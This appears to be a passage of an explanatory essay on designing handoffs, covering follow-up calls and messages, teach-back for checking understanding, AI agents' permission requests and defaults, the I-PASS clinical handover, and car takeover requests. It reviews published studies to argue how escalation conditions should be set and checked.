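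A trial in a wealthier country had a similar result. *Comparison of As-Needed and Scheduled Posthospitalization Follow-up for Children Hospitalized for Bronchiolitis* (2020) randomised 304 US children recovering from a common chest infection. In the as-needed group, 19% had a follow-up visit, compared with 81% in the scheduled group. Parents in the as-needed group were no more anxious a week later. Readmissions did not differ significantly, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest increase. In an editorial quoted by Physician's Weekly, Jay Berry and Jonathan Mansbach warned that the result does not justify calling as-needed visits superior.

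Fixed follow-up dates are also less effective outside a trial. In hospital records analysed in *The association between outpatient follow-up visits and all-cause non-elective 30-day readmissions*, only about 30% of patients with an appointment within two days of discharge saw a doctor in that time. In the Congo, some health workers went looking for the children who were due back, which contributed to the 78.7% return rate.

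### Follow-up calls

The third arrangement is to seek people out, which hospitals usually do by telephone. Fruhan and Bills (2022), in *Association of a Callback Program With Emergency Department Revisit Rates*, followed 8,110 patients who went home from the emergency department of one US county hospital. On some days the hospital listed every eligible patient for an automated call two days later, which offered a call back from a clinician. On other days it listed nobody. Within a week, 7.6% of the patients on the list had returned to the emergency department, compared with 10.3% of the others.

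The hospital did not assign patients to the two groups at random. Patients with three or more emergency visits in the previous six months, who are more likely to return, made up 7.3% of the group that was called and 11.2% of the group that was not. When Fruhan and Bills analysed these frequent visitors separately, those who were called had about half the odds of returning (odds ratio 0.49). Among all other patients, the difference was not statistically significant. The study also left out about a quarter of eligible visits because the hospital had no telephone number for the patient, and those patients may have needed a call most.

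Two further calculations from the published counts make it hard to believe that the calls had a large effect. Only 32% of called patients answered, but those who did not answer also returned less often (8.2%) than patients who were not called. The called group also made about 82 fewer visits than it would have made at the other group's rate. Clinicians gave practical help in only 115 calls, so about seven in ten of those calls would have had to prevent a visit to account for the difference. The groups probably differed from the start in ways that the study did not measure. Fewer returns might not be a benefit anyway, since some of the missing visits may have been necessary.

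There is little randomised evidence on follow-up calls. *The effect of a telephone follow-up call for older patients*, a systematic review, found only two controlled studies. *Strategies for improving ED-related outcomes of older adults* reports that in the smaller one, 22% of patients who had a nurse's call returned, compared with 27% of those who had no call and 33% of those who had a placebo call. With 120 patients, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

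The calls revealed problems that patients had not raised themselves. Of the 757 people in Fruhan and Bills's study who reached the question about a call from a clinician, 43% asked for one. Those whom clinicians reached often needed help with appointments, medicines or understanding when to return.

### When the person never answers

Most people may not reply to a follow-up message. Huxford, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring two-way text messages for post-discharge follow-up and quality improvement*, describe a Ugandan hospital that texted caregivers a week after a child went home, asking them to reply "1" if the child had improved or "2" if not. The hospital later added a reminder after three days, and a nurse called anyone who had not replied within seven days.

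Of the 6,469 messages delivered, 4,551 (70%) got no reply. Children in this no-reply group were less likely to have been readmitted to hospital than children reported as "not improved" (0.7% compared with 2%). But the no-reply group was more than seven times as large, so it contained 33 of the 45 readmissions in the two groups and all three deaths. If the hospital had treated no reply as "improved", it would not have known about any of those 33 readmissions or the three deaths.

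A missing reply was therefore weak evidence in either direction. When nurses asked people why they had not replied, 39% gave a technical reason such as a broken phone, 18% had not known how to reply, and only 1% were not interested. The reply rate rose from 20% to 40% over 14 months as the hospital moved the message from morning to late afternoon, simplified the wording and showed caregivers how to answer, among other changes.

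The schedule was also too slow to rescue a child who was deteriorating quickly. A nurse called a silent family no sooner than two weeks after the child went home, so the call could only record a death that happened before then.

### Messages from an AI system

An AI assistant could send the man with the stomach ache a message at 9 the next morning, if he agrees and the product can send notifications. It should tell him beforehand what the message will and won't do:

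> I'll message you at 9 tomorrow to ask about the ache. You shouldn't wait for my message if the pain moves to the lower right, or if it hurts to walk or cough. I can't alert anyone if you don't reply, so you should ask someone to look in on you before then.

The second sentence is there because Källander and colleagues warn that families with a booked visit may wait for it while the child gets worse. The third is there because a chatbot usually has no equivalent of the hospital nurse who rings silent patients, and a promise to "check in" can easily sound like a promise to send help.

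The morning message should still work if he reads it and doesn't reply:

> Is the ache gone, the same or worse? If you still have it, call your GP today, whether or not you answer this.

System-initiated contact can be added to the other arrangements. In a US programme described in *Patient Interaction Phenotypes With an Automated SMS Text Message–Based Program*, patients got check-in texts that became less frequent over 30 days, and could also text "Call" at any time. The practice rang back within one business day, which is soon enough for a question about tablets but far too slow for possible appendicitis on a Friday night. The software accepted only variants of yes and no. A language model could also handle a reply such as "not really, he's hot again", provided somebody has decided what should happen next.

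Checks on an agent's work can often run without a person. For a new backup routine, the agent could schedule a test restore for the following night, because no user will notice if a backup fails. It should report success as well as failure, since silence could otherwise mean either that the backup works or that the test never ran.

### When an agent's question goes unanswered

An agent may also stop halfway through a task to ask permission. What happens next depends on its *harness*, the program around a language model that runs its tools and controls what it may do without asking (Joshi, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, 2026). In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for a personal AI agent, the agent pauses until the person answers. This prevents unapproved actions, but a job that stops on Friday evening may still be waiting on Monday.

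*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording shared work between people and agents, describes a "whisper" as an alternative to open-ended waiting. The agent asks a narrow question with a short list of answers, a deadline, and a default that applies if nobody answers in time.

In an example from Shahid and colleagues, an employee asks a company's chatbot whether parental leave for adoption is the same as for a birth. The policy does not say, so the chatbot asks the human resources team to choose between "yes-same", "no-different" and "needs-case-by-case" by 17:00. If nobody answers in time, the default is "needs-case-by-case", so the employee gets no false promise and the question stays open for a person to decide. The protocol also records "I should not decide this" separately from silence, because that reply is a reason to ask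 someone else, while silence may only mean that the person was away. Shahid and colleagues have published working software but no study of how people use these questions.

Sometimes "proceed" is a reasonable default. Let *q* be the chance that the person would have refused, L the loss if the agent goes ahead wrongly, and D the cost of an unnecessary delay. By the same reasoning as for the escalation threshold, going ahead has the lower expected cost when:

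*q* < D/(D + L)

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to rename a draft file. Undoing a mistake would be about as much trouble as a delay, so the agent can go ahead if the person would probably agree. If it is deciding whether to delete old customer records, and a wrong deletion would be 999 times as harmful as a delay, it needs to be more than 99.9% sure that the person would agree. The person's silence can't justify that much confidence, because they may never have seen the question.

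Proceeding by default is unsafe when the action is hard to undo, affects someone who has not agreed to it, or needs permission that the agent does not already have. Several recent designs restrict it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) allows an expired approval to lead only to "Terminate or Hold", and *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) never approves a permission request or a high-risk confirmation automatically, however much autonomy the user has granted. Neither paper tests whether these design rules prevent harm.

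Waiting for an answer can also be dangerous. If a bank's agent suspects that a thief is emptying an account, waiting all night could cost the customer everything in it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* suggests human approval for permanently blocking an account. A temporary freeze, if the bank has authorised it in advance, stops the loss and is easy to reverse in the morning. The best default is often a small, reversible step like this, and the agent should state it in its question: "If I don't hear from you by 22:00, I'll freeze the card until you call."

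In health advice, "proceeding" when a person is silent means assuming that they are well. The Ugandan results show why a system should not close a case on that assumption.

### A rule for choosing

Four questions settle most cases.

1. *Can the recipient notice the problem getting worse?* If so, start with conditional return. If the problem is invisible, or the person may be too ill or confused to act, someone or something else has to check.
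2. *How fast could it become serious?* A check has to come before the harm. If the danger develops within hours, the recipient needs a condition and a place to go at once, because a message tomorrow may be too late.
3. *Is the check worth its cost?* Let *u* be the chance that the check finds, in time, a serious problem that the recipient would not have acted on. With M again as the harm of missing it and K as the cost of the check, the check is worth adding when *u*M > K. In Ethiopia, fixed visits meant about 87 extra visits for every 100 children and no measurable fall in serious illness, so *u* was probably small. If a test restore costs £5 and losing the data would cost £50,000, the test pays for itself if it catches more than one hidden failure in 10,000.
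4. *Who is responsible for the check, and for what happens if nobody answers?* The handoff should name them. If no person or service has agreed to act on silence, the system should say so and help the recipient find someone who will.

| Case | Noticeable? | Speed | Arrangement | Who acts on silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild stomach ache | Usually | Hours to days | Conditions tonight, and a message at 9 tomorrow | A friend he has asked to look in |
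| Damp ceiling | Yes, with a pencil line | Usually days | Conditions, and a fixed look on Friday | The householder |
| New backup routine | No | Unknown | Automatic test restore every week | A named engineer, if no report arrives |
| Older person alone after a bump to the head | Perhaps not | Hours | Medical advice now; if a clinician agrees to home care, someone stays | The person staying |

In the last case, a chatbot should not offer to do the checking itself. Someone with bleeding in the brain may become too drowsy to read a message, so the people who most need the check would be the least likely to answer it.

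## Choosing the format and checking that it was understood

An escalation condition works only if the recipient remembers it, or can find it, when the warning sign it describes appears. Many patients cannot restate theirs soon after hearing it. *Patient Comprehension of Emergency Department Care and Instructions* (Engel, Heisler and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with 140 emergency patients or their main carers after discharge. The researchers compared the medical record with what each person recalled about the diagnosis, the care given, care at home and when to return. Only 22% of those interviewed matched the record completely on all four, and 51% fell short on at least two.

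When people's understanding was deficient, they noticed a difficulty only 20% of the time. Asking "Is that clear?" is therefore a poor check, because most people who need help will say yes. In *Patient-Reported Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a pilot study that relied on patients' own ratings, only 4% to 8% reported poor understanding. A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is also a self-rating, so it has the same weakness.

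Engel and colleagues counted even harmless gaps as deficiencies. *Patient understanding of discharge instructions in the emergency department* (Sheikh, Brezar and colleagues, 2018) used a stricter definition. Medical students in Ottawa wrote down what doctors told 100 patients and questioned the patients as soon as the doctor left. Two doctors then rated the answers, using "poor" for a misunderstanding that could lead to harm. Of the 80 patients whose doctors told them when to return, 64% had poor understanding or none. The figure was 73% in the lowest income group and 41% in the highest.

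Among older patients, the results depend heavily on the topic. *Discharge instruction comprehension by older adults in the emergency department* (2024) combined seven studies and estimated that 81% of patients understood how to care for themselves, 76% understood their follow-up and 41% understood their medicines. For return precautions, the escalation conditions in discharge instructions, the studies disagreed too much to average. The proportion who understood them ranged from 35% to 71%, according to Syrek and Kolacki (2025), in *Do Patients Understand Their Discharge Instructions?*

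### Spoken, written and video instructions

Patients seem to understand written and video instructions better than speech alone, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages. The table shows the results from *Patient Discharge Instructions in the Emergency Department and Their Effects on Comprehension* (Hoek, Anker and colleagues, 2019).

| Format | Studies averaged | Average correct recall | 95% confidence interval | Range across studies |
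|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken only | 11 | 47% | 32–62% | 8–94% |
| Written | 22 | 58% | 44–71% | 23–92% |
| Video | 6 | 67% | 58–76% | 54–89% |

The differences between formats were not statistically significant. Each average also comes from a different set of studies, with different patients, questions and delays before the test. People who got written instructions had usually heard spoken ones too, and the videos often covered more complicated topics, so video may look less effective than it is.

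Among patients given only spoken advice, the results ranged from 8% who could answer every question about their medicines to 94% who remembered that they should see their GP. This gap shows how much the task matters, since the second group had a single simple thing to remember. An AI system may therefore help people more by giving them fewer things to remember than by changing the medium.

Trials that compare formats directly are more informative. *Speak Fast, Use Jargon, and Don't Repeat Yourself* (Atzema, Austin and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in which patients at a Toronto emergency department were randomly assigned to usual care, with or without a link to a short video about their diagnosis. Three to seven days later, a research assistant telephoned them and asked three questions. The video group scored 2.5 out of 3 on average and the others 2.1. After adjustment, the odds of a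 perfect score were 3.5 times as high with the video (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.2).

The trial probably overstates the benefit. The researchers based the questions on the topics in the videos, and patients knew someone would call to test them. More people in the video group refused to answer, which left 58 in that group and 75 in the other. Some of those who refused said they hadn't watched the video, so the results largely exclude people who never opened the link and couldn't have benefited from it.

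For parents of ill children, the best format may depend on the goal. *Effectiveness of safety netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2025) is a *network meta-analysis*, which can compare two formats that no trial tested against each other by using each one's results against a common alternative, such as usual care. Across 30 studies, video, websites and spoken advice all seemed to improve parents' knowledge, with odds ratios from 2.33 to 4.52. Paper seemed to improve knowledge only a little (1.18 to 1.62) but may have reduced return visits, perhaps because parents used the sheet when they needed it and had no reason to memorise it.

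In the studies that Hoek and colleagues reviewed, adding illustrations improved recall, but adding stories from other parents or follow-up telephone calls did not. Patients also differ in how they want to receive instructions. In Ottawa, 81% of patients wanted to hear them from the doctor in person. Online material appealed to 26% of the highest income group but only about 8% of everyone else, and only people in the lowest income group asked for a call from a nurse. Sheikh and colleagues warn that new technology may not help the patients who understand least.

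For most AI handoffs, these findings support using a short written message that the person can keep, with a picture or video if they have to do something unfamiliar, such as press a glass against a rash. The system should also offer to read the message aloud or help print it, because a video link is the option that people who struggle with online material are most likely to ignore.

### Reading level, order and something to keep

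Health writers in the US commonly aim for a sixth-grade reading level (ages 11 to 12), but hospitals often miss that target. Russell, Jacobson and Pavlic (2024), in *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, cite one hospital whose information for trauma patients was at least four grades too hard on average. Simplifying written instructions significantly improved recall in two of the studies in Hoek's review.

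A good reading score does not mean that the advice is good, however. One common measure, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Here is how it scores three ways of telling the man with the stomach ache when to seek help.

| Advice | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Return to the emergency department if abdominal pain migrates to the right lower quadrant." | 14 | 26 | 11.8 |
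| "If the pain moves to the lower right of your belly, go to hospital tonight." | 15 | 20 | 6.0 |
| "If it gets worse, come back." | 6 | 6 | −1.5 |

The second version is much easier to read than the first and keeps everything he needs. The third gets the best score because it leaves out the sign, the place and the time. A developer who rewards a model only for low reading scores could therefore train it to give generic advice.

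There is less evidence on layout. Russell and colleagues wrote templates for 12 common diagnoses, with subheadings, bullet points and simpler language. Each template covered the diagnosis, new medicines, care at home, how long the illness should last, reasons to return and whom to see next. Patients who got a template understood more than earlier patients whose doctors had written instructions in their own format, and the gains were significant on two topics, how long the illness should last and when to return.

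This was a pilot with 25 patients before the change and 20 after it. The two groups had different diagnoses, and the doctors who used the templates had volunteered. The templates changed the wording, layout and content together, so nobody can tell which change helped. Results elsewhere are mixed. Gorlick, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions*, found seven studies of standard written instructions for educating patients. Understanding improved in four and did not change in two, and the seventh only described a study plan.

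One detail of the pilot suits AI handoffs well. Russell and colleagues let patients look at their instructions while answering, so they were testing whether people could find the answer. That is closer to what the man will do at 11 at night, with the message still on his phone. He will be looking for what to do about a new pain, so it makes sense to group the signs by the action they call for:

> **Stomach ache: advice from Tuesday, 4 pm**
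>
> **Now:** Stay at home.
>
> **Go to an emergency department on Tuesday night if either of these lasts an hour:**
> - pain in the lower right of your belly
> - pain when you walk or cough
>
> **Go at once if** the pain suddenly becomes severe.
>
> **Call your GP on Wednesday if** you still have the ache at 9 am.
>
> **Why:** It could be appendicitis.

The message is short enough to fit on a phone screen and to forward to the friend who has agreed to check on him. A long chat is a bad place to keep instructions because the important advice may sit between unrelated answers.

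Excessive length seems to be common in printed advice too. *Older adults experience of transition to the community from the emergency department* identified four studies in which older patients received written information, and all four included complaints that it was too long or hard to understand. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs* (2025) reports that patients understood better when doctors gave them a one-page summary, explained it aloud and asked them to repeat the main points. The doctors made all three changes together, so the summary may explain only part of the improvement.

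### Instructions written by language models

According to *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* (2026), recent studies show that language models can make medical instructions substantially easier to read and understand. But up to 18% of the discharge materials that earlier models produced contained inaccuracies that could have caused harm. Newer models make fewer such errors, but the earlier rate is still a reason to check their work.

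How far a text can be simplified depends partly on the original. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (2025), a model simplified hospital summaries from a college reading level to a tenth-grade level, still well above sixth grade. The new versions were longer because the model explained medical terms as well as replacing them. Experts thought lay readers would understand them well. The researchers suspect that simplifying very complex documents further could remove critical information.

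An omission is harder to notice than a difficult word, especially for a patient who never sees the original. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) describes a patient whose doctor had lowered the dose of one blood pressure drug, stopped two others, replaced one of those, atenolol, with metoprolol, and prescribed two blood thinners. One model's discharge instructions did not mention any medicines. A second model, which had more detailed instructions for the task, included metoprolol and the blood thinners but left out the direction to stop atenolol. A patient who still had atenolol at home might take it with metoprolol, and both drugs slow the heart. In another case, a model's text included clinical details that were not in the doctor's version.

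Expert ratings can miss such problems if the experts score only the text's general quality. They also cannot show what patients will understand. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* (2026), 62 health professionals rated instructions for taking medicines. ChatGPT-4.0 had a median score of 88.4. A small Llama model scored 66.5 alone and 79.9 with access to patient leaflets, but the improvement was not statistically significant. No patients took part, and ChatGPT-4.0 is now an old model.

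In a safer procedure, the system could list every medicine to start, stop or change, every warning sign, and every time and place before rewriting anything. It could then check that the new version keeps the meaning of each item and adds nothing. A clinician can check such a list much faster than they can compare two full documents. For escalation conditions, a developer might not let the model rewrite the threshold, because changing "or" to "and" would barely affect the reading level but could keep someone with appendicitis at home.

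### How teach-back works

Even clear, accurate instructions can leave someone with the wrong idea. *Teach-back* means asking the recipient to restate the instructions in their own words, then correcting what is wrong. The usual steps are:

1. Explain the instructions in plain language.
2. Ask an open question, such as "Which symptoms would make you come back?"
3. Compare the answer with the instructions.
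4. If something is wrong or missing, explain that part again in different words.
5. Ask about that part once more.

Suppose the man with the stomach ache says he will go to hospital "if the pain moves and it hurts to walk". He has remembered both signs and where to go, but he thinks he needs to have both before going. He would still have answered yes to "Do you understand?" The system can correct him by saying, "Either one is enough, if it lasts an hour."

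*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of the method at an emergency department in Delft, the Netherlands. From June to November 2018, 239 patients had the standard conversation with a doctor. The researchers then trained the nurses, and from November to January another 244 patients had the same conversation followed by teach-back with a nurse. In both periods, a researcher listened to the doctor, questioned the patient before they left, and telephoned them two to four days later. The table gives the share of patients whose understanding was incomplete, excluding topics their doctor had not discussed.

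| Topic | Standard, at discharge | Teach-back, at discharge | Standard, days later | Teach-back, days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 18.8% | 2.5% | 19.1% | 8.3% |
| Treatment | 21.8% | 4.1% | 25.8% | 9.2% |
| Follow-up | 13.4% | 3.8% | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| Return precautions | 41.3% | 8.1% | 51.4% | 30.1% |
| At least one of these | 49.0% | 11.9% | 53.1% | 34.1% |

Return precautions were the hardest topic in both groups and improved the most in percentage points. The teach-back conversation took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds, on top of 3 minutes 11 seconds for the doctor's explanation.

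The figures at discharge overstate the benefit of teach-back, because patients had just rehearsed the answers with a nurse when a researcher asked nearly the same questions. The later figures are a better guide to what people remember at home, and by then the gap on return precautions had narrowed from 33 percentage points to 21. The study was not randomised, and the researchers who scored the answers knew which group each patient was in. Also, 68% of the standard group went home at peak hours, compared with 44% of the teach-back group. After adjusting for this and other differences, only education and the complexity of the problem significantly affected scores.

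Patients in Delft did not usually get written instructions. Teach-back might add less for people who have a clear message to look at, but it could still reveal that they have misread it.

Doctors mentioned return precautions to only 304 of the 483 patients (63%), partly because nurses explained them to patients who needed a cast. The omission still limits what teach-back can achieve. The published percentages imply that doctors gave return precautions to 143 patients in the standard group, and that 84 of them, or 35% of the whole group, understood them fully. In the teach-back group, the equivalent figure is 148 of 244 (61%). Doctors had given many of the remaining patients no precautions to repeat, so checking that a handoff includes an escalation condition has to come before checking that it was understood.

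### Other evidence on teach-back

Other studies generally support teach-back, but few cover return precautions in much detail. Hoek and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Griffey and colleagues in which teach-back improved understanding of follow-up instructions among patients with limited health literacy, but not understanding of the diagnosis or treatment. In *The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior* (2026), 55% of patients taught with teach-back after aortic surgery fully mastered their instructions, compared with 40% of those who had routine nursing.

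A second Dutch study is harder to interpret. In *Teach-back of discharge instructions in the emergency department*, Hesselink, Sir and colleagues (2021) telephoned 137 older patients within 72 hours of discharge, about half of whom had been discharged before the hospital introduced teach-back. With teach-back, 92% fully remembered their medication instructions, compared with 50% without it. Hesselink and colleagues also report a significant gain for follow-up appointments but no significant gain for return precautions. However, their counts for each of these topics match the odds ratio for the other, so the gain may have been in return precautions instead.

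Some people dislike teach-back. Gorlick and colleagues reviewed seven studies of it in emergency departments and concluded that it improved comprehension but reduced satisfaction. In one study, patients found it "condescending". But in Hesselink and colleagues' study, 65 of the 67 older patients who experienced teach-back expressed no negative feelings about it. Staff had been trained to make clear that they were not testing the patient, which may have helped.

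Staff can also think they are using teach-back when they are not. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a study in which trainee doctors believed they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. That rose to 53% after training. This problem is easier to avoid with an AI system, because its developer can program the teach-back question to appear every time and count how often people answer it.

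### What understanding adds to the 1,000 handoffs

In the earlier example of 1,000 handoffs, the broad condition brought back 18 of the 20 people with an undetected serious problem, assuming that everyone understood it and acted on it. If those 18 people understood their instructions as well as the patients in Delft did when they left hospital, about 11 would know that their problem met the condition after a standard explanation, and about 17 would know after teach-back. A few days later, the figures would be about 9 and 13.

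Without teach-back, the broad condition could catch fewer problems than the 12 that the narrow one caught when everybody understood it. Choosing the right threshold is of limited use if two people in five don't know what it is. Nurses would spend about 27.5 hours on 1,000 teach-back conversations so that 6 more people with a serious problem knew when to return, or roughly four and a half hours for each of those 6. Having software ask the question costs almost nothing, but people still spend time answering it.

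These numbers are only illustrative. Mahajan and colleagues counted partial understanding as a deficit, but someone who half remembers a warning may still go back, especially if the pain is bad.

People who know what to do also don't always do it. *Older adults experience of transition to the community from the emergency department* cites an American study in which only 35% of older patients said they were following their medicine instructions four days after discharge, although they had them in writing. If two-thirds of the people who know the condition act on it, about 7 of the 18 would return after a standard explanation and about 11 after teach-back. Those who know the condition but don't act on it may have no transport, fear looking foolish or decide to wait another hour, and repeating the instructions would not solve these problems.

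### What a chatbot should ask

A chatbot can use teach-back, but the method needs some changes. A patient who has only heard the instructions has to reconstruct them from memory. In a chat, the advice is still on the screen, and the person can copy it without thinking about it. It is better to describe a situation and ask what they would do:

> Can I check that I explained this clearly? Imagine it's 11 tonight. The pain is still around your navel, but it has hurt to cough since 10. What would you do?

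The right answer is to go to an emergency department, because coughing has hurt for an hour. Someone who thinks the pain must also move will say they would stay at home. The question therefore tests for the mistake most likely to do harm, which having the person repeat the list might not reveal. The developer or a clinician should write down the correct answer in advance, so that the model checks the reply against it instead of accepting anything that sounds sensible.

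One question is enough to check understanding when the person can safely wait, needs to remember one main condition for seeking help and can reread the rest. Two or three may be worthwhile when someone has several medicine changes or is caring for another person, because people can understand a diagnosis and still not know when to return for care. A chatbot should skip the check for trivial matters, such as a paper cut, and when the person needs help immediately. If it has told someone to call 911, it is more useful to ask whether they have called.

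The system should give the person the full advice before asking a question to check their understanding, and should leave the advice available whether or not they answer. Withholding the instructions until someone passed a test would most harm the people who found the test hardest. If the person doesn't reply, the system should not record that they understood. The studies in Delft and Nijmegen used hospital staff, so they do not show how many people would answer a chatbot or how many would find the question annoying.

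### What an agent should ask before a risky action

A tick box is the easiest check to build and probably the least informative. Suppose an agent wants to restore a shop's database from last night's backup, which would erase every order since midnight. The owner may tick a box labelled "I understand that recent data will be lost" while thinking of something else. Typing the name of the database shows only that they have read the name. If the agent asks "Which orders will disappear if I do this?" and the owner answers "none", the agent can correct the misunderstanding before restoring the backup.

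If an agent asked such questions before every edit, people would soon tire of them and start giving the shortest reply that worked. The questions are best kept for actions that are hard to undo and have a consequence the person could easily miss.

A skilled reviewer may reasonably object to repeating an agent's report back to it. The agent can instead check their understanding by asking a question they cannot answer sensibly without understanding the open risk: "I haven't tested changing a password and then signing in on another device. Should I test it before release, or will you?" A reply of "looks good" does not answer this question, so the agent can tell that it needs to ask again. A real answer also settles who will do the test.

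### What current products check

Products that hand a case from an AI system to a person seem to concentrate on passing on the information. *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, published in November 2026, reports that Salesforce's Agentforce, Copilot Studio and Fin all pass cases on without any documented test of whether the person taking over has understood them. The researchers chose the three products to illustrate a design, not to survey the industry, and relied largely on the companies' documentation. Customers may add checks of their own.

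The researchers propose that a team taking over a system should show that it can use what it has received. Its members would explain what the system covers, apply their knowledge to a problem, find the right expert and name the questions that remain open. This is more than the short summary that a receiving clinician gives in some hospital handovers. It would be excessive for someone taking over a complaint about a late parcel, but makes more sense for a team taking over a power plant's control software.

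They also point out that repeating something correctly does not prove that a person thoroughly understands it, and that a quiz result alone does not show that someone is ready to make a design decision. The man with the stomach ache could answer correctly about coughing and still not know what to do if he starts vomiting. A single question tests only one part of the advice, so it should cover the part where a mistake would be most dangerous.

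Recording who understood what can also become intrusive. An employer might use the record to rank staff, and few people would want a health app to keep a list of their misunderstandings. Developers can learn what they need from totals instead. If a third of users say they would stay at home when coughing has hurt for an hour, the developer should rewrite the condition, and can do so without knowing who those users were.

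## Handing control to a professional or operator

When an AI system hands a case to a professional, it can leave out much of the explanation a patient would need. A nurse already knows what ketoacidosis is, and a customer service representative knows how to issue a refund. But they lack the case history, and often the time to read it. The man with the stomach ache could reread his instructions all evening, but a nurse who takes over a chat may have a frightened patient waiting for a reply, and a driver whose automated car signals them to take over is already moving at motorway speed.

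Hospital doctors hand over patients at every change of shift, usually with a few minutes for each, while drivers taking over from an automated car may have only seconds. Both cases have lessons for AI systems that escalate decisions to staff.

### I-PASS, element by element

I-PASS is a structure for handovers between hospital doctors, named after its five elements. The table applies it to an invented patient, a six-year-old girl with asthma.

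| Element | What the doctors say |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | "She's stable, but keep a close eye on her." |
| Patient summary | "She came in this morning with an asthma attack and now needs her inhaler every three hours." |
| Action list | "Examine her at 10 tonight." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | "If she needs the inhaler more than every two hours, examine her straight away and call the senior doctor." |
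| Synthesis by receiver | "So I see her at 10, or sooner if three hours becomes two, and then I call the senior." |

Severity comes first because the incoming doctor takes over many patients at once and must decide whom to see first. The summary explains how the patient reached this point, and the action list gives the remaining tasks.

The contingency plan is an escalation condition for someone who can examine and treat the patient. Researchers testing I-PASS also accepted an explicit statement that no problems were expected as a contingency plan. This is useful because a blank could mean either that nothing is likely to go wrong or that the outgoing doctor forgot to consider it. In the last element, the incoming doctor restates the plan, much as a patient does in teach-back.

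### The nine-hospital study

The main evidence for I-PASS comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a study of nine training programmes for children's doctors in the US and Canada. The researchers counted errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then counted again during the same months of the following year. Nurses searched medical records, incident reports and doctors' daily surveys for possible errors. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change.

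| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 5,516 | 5,224 |
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Medication errors per 100 admissions | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Spoken handover, minutes per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while handovers took about as long as before. Harm that better communication could not have prevented barely changed, so the researchers were probably not just recording fewer events of every kind.

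The study did not randomise hospitals, and the nurses who searched for errors knew whether I-PASS had started. Errors fell significantly at six hospitals, and at one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, although that increase could be chance. Without the hospital that had the biggest drop, from 54.0 to 29.8, the crude overall reduction is about 17%. Medication errors, the largest category, did not fall significantly.

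Later studies consistently found that I-PASS improves handovers, but their results conflict on whether patients benefit. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes extending the programme to 32 hospitals, half of them treating adults in general medicine. The share of spoken handovers that usually or always contained all five elements rose from 20% to 66%. Doctors in training reported 47% fewer cases of harm from bad handovers, and the major cases they reported fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year.

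This is weaker evidence than the original study because the doctors who reported the harm knew about the programme, and about 41% of the surveys went unanswered. The organisers also chose the hospitals from 80 applicants, partly for their institutional support. Several of the researchers have a financial interest in a company that trains hospitals in handovers, although independent statisticians analysed the data.

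Elsewhere, better handovers did not lead to measurably better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine quality measures were still better after 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly. Readmissions are a crude test, because a readmission weeks later may have little to do with one night's handover. Jorro-Barón and colleagues (2021) provide stronger evidence from a trial that introduced I-PASS in stages to Argentine children's intensive care units. They found better compliance but no difference in preventable harm. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese hospital, also reports improvement in every element, and describes how supply shortages and fragmented records made the change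 harder.

### Whether the contingency plans did the work

The nine-hospital study cannot show that the contingency plans, which an AI developer could easily add to a message, prevented the harm. The programme also included a two-hour workshop, role-play, a computer course, training for senior doctors, observation with feedback, new written forms and a publicity campaign. Any of these could have reduced errors, and so could the other four elements of I-PASS.

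Contingency plans became more common in the written handovers at all nine hospitals, including the three where errors did not fall significantly. In the 32-hospital study, the share of spoken handovers that usually or always had good if-then plans rose from 29% to 78%. But good patient summaries and restatements by the receiver became more common at the same time, so the effects of the three changes cannot be separated.

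The main reason to include a contingency plan is therefore that it helps the recipient recognize and respond to changes they might otherwise miss. The night doctor did not see the girl this morning and may not know that a change from three hours to two is a bad sign. Software developers could test this benefit more easily than a hospital could, by leaving the plan out of a random half of low-risk handoffs.

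### Takeover requests in cars

A takeover request is a signal from an automated car that the driver must start driving. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) calls it a "transition demand". The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020).

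The process has four steps:

1. *The car asks.* For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For an unplanned one, such as roadworks, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
2. *The car keeps driving.* It also turns off any film or game on its built-in screen.
3. *The warning intensifies* within four seconds of the request.
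4. *The car stops by itself* if the driver does not respond. It may begin this "minimum risk manoeuvre" no earlier than ten seconds after the request, unless the car or the system has a severe failure, in which case it may begin at once.

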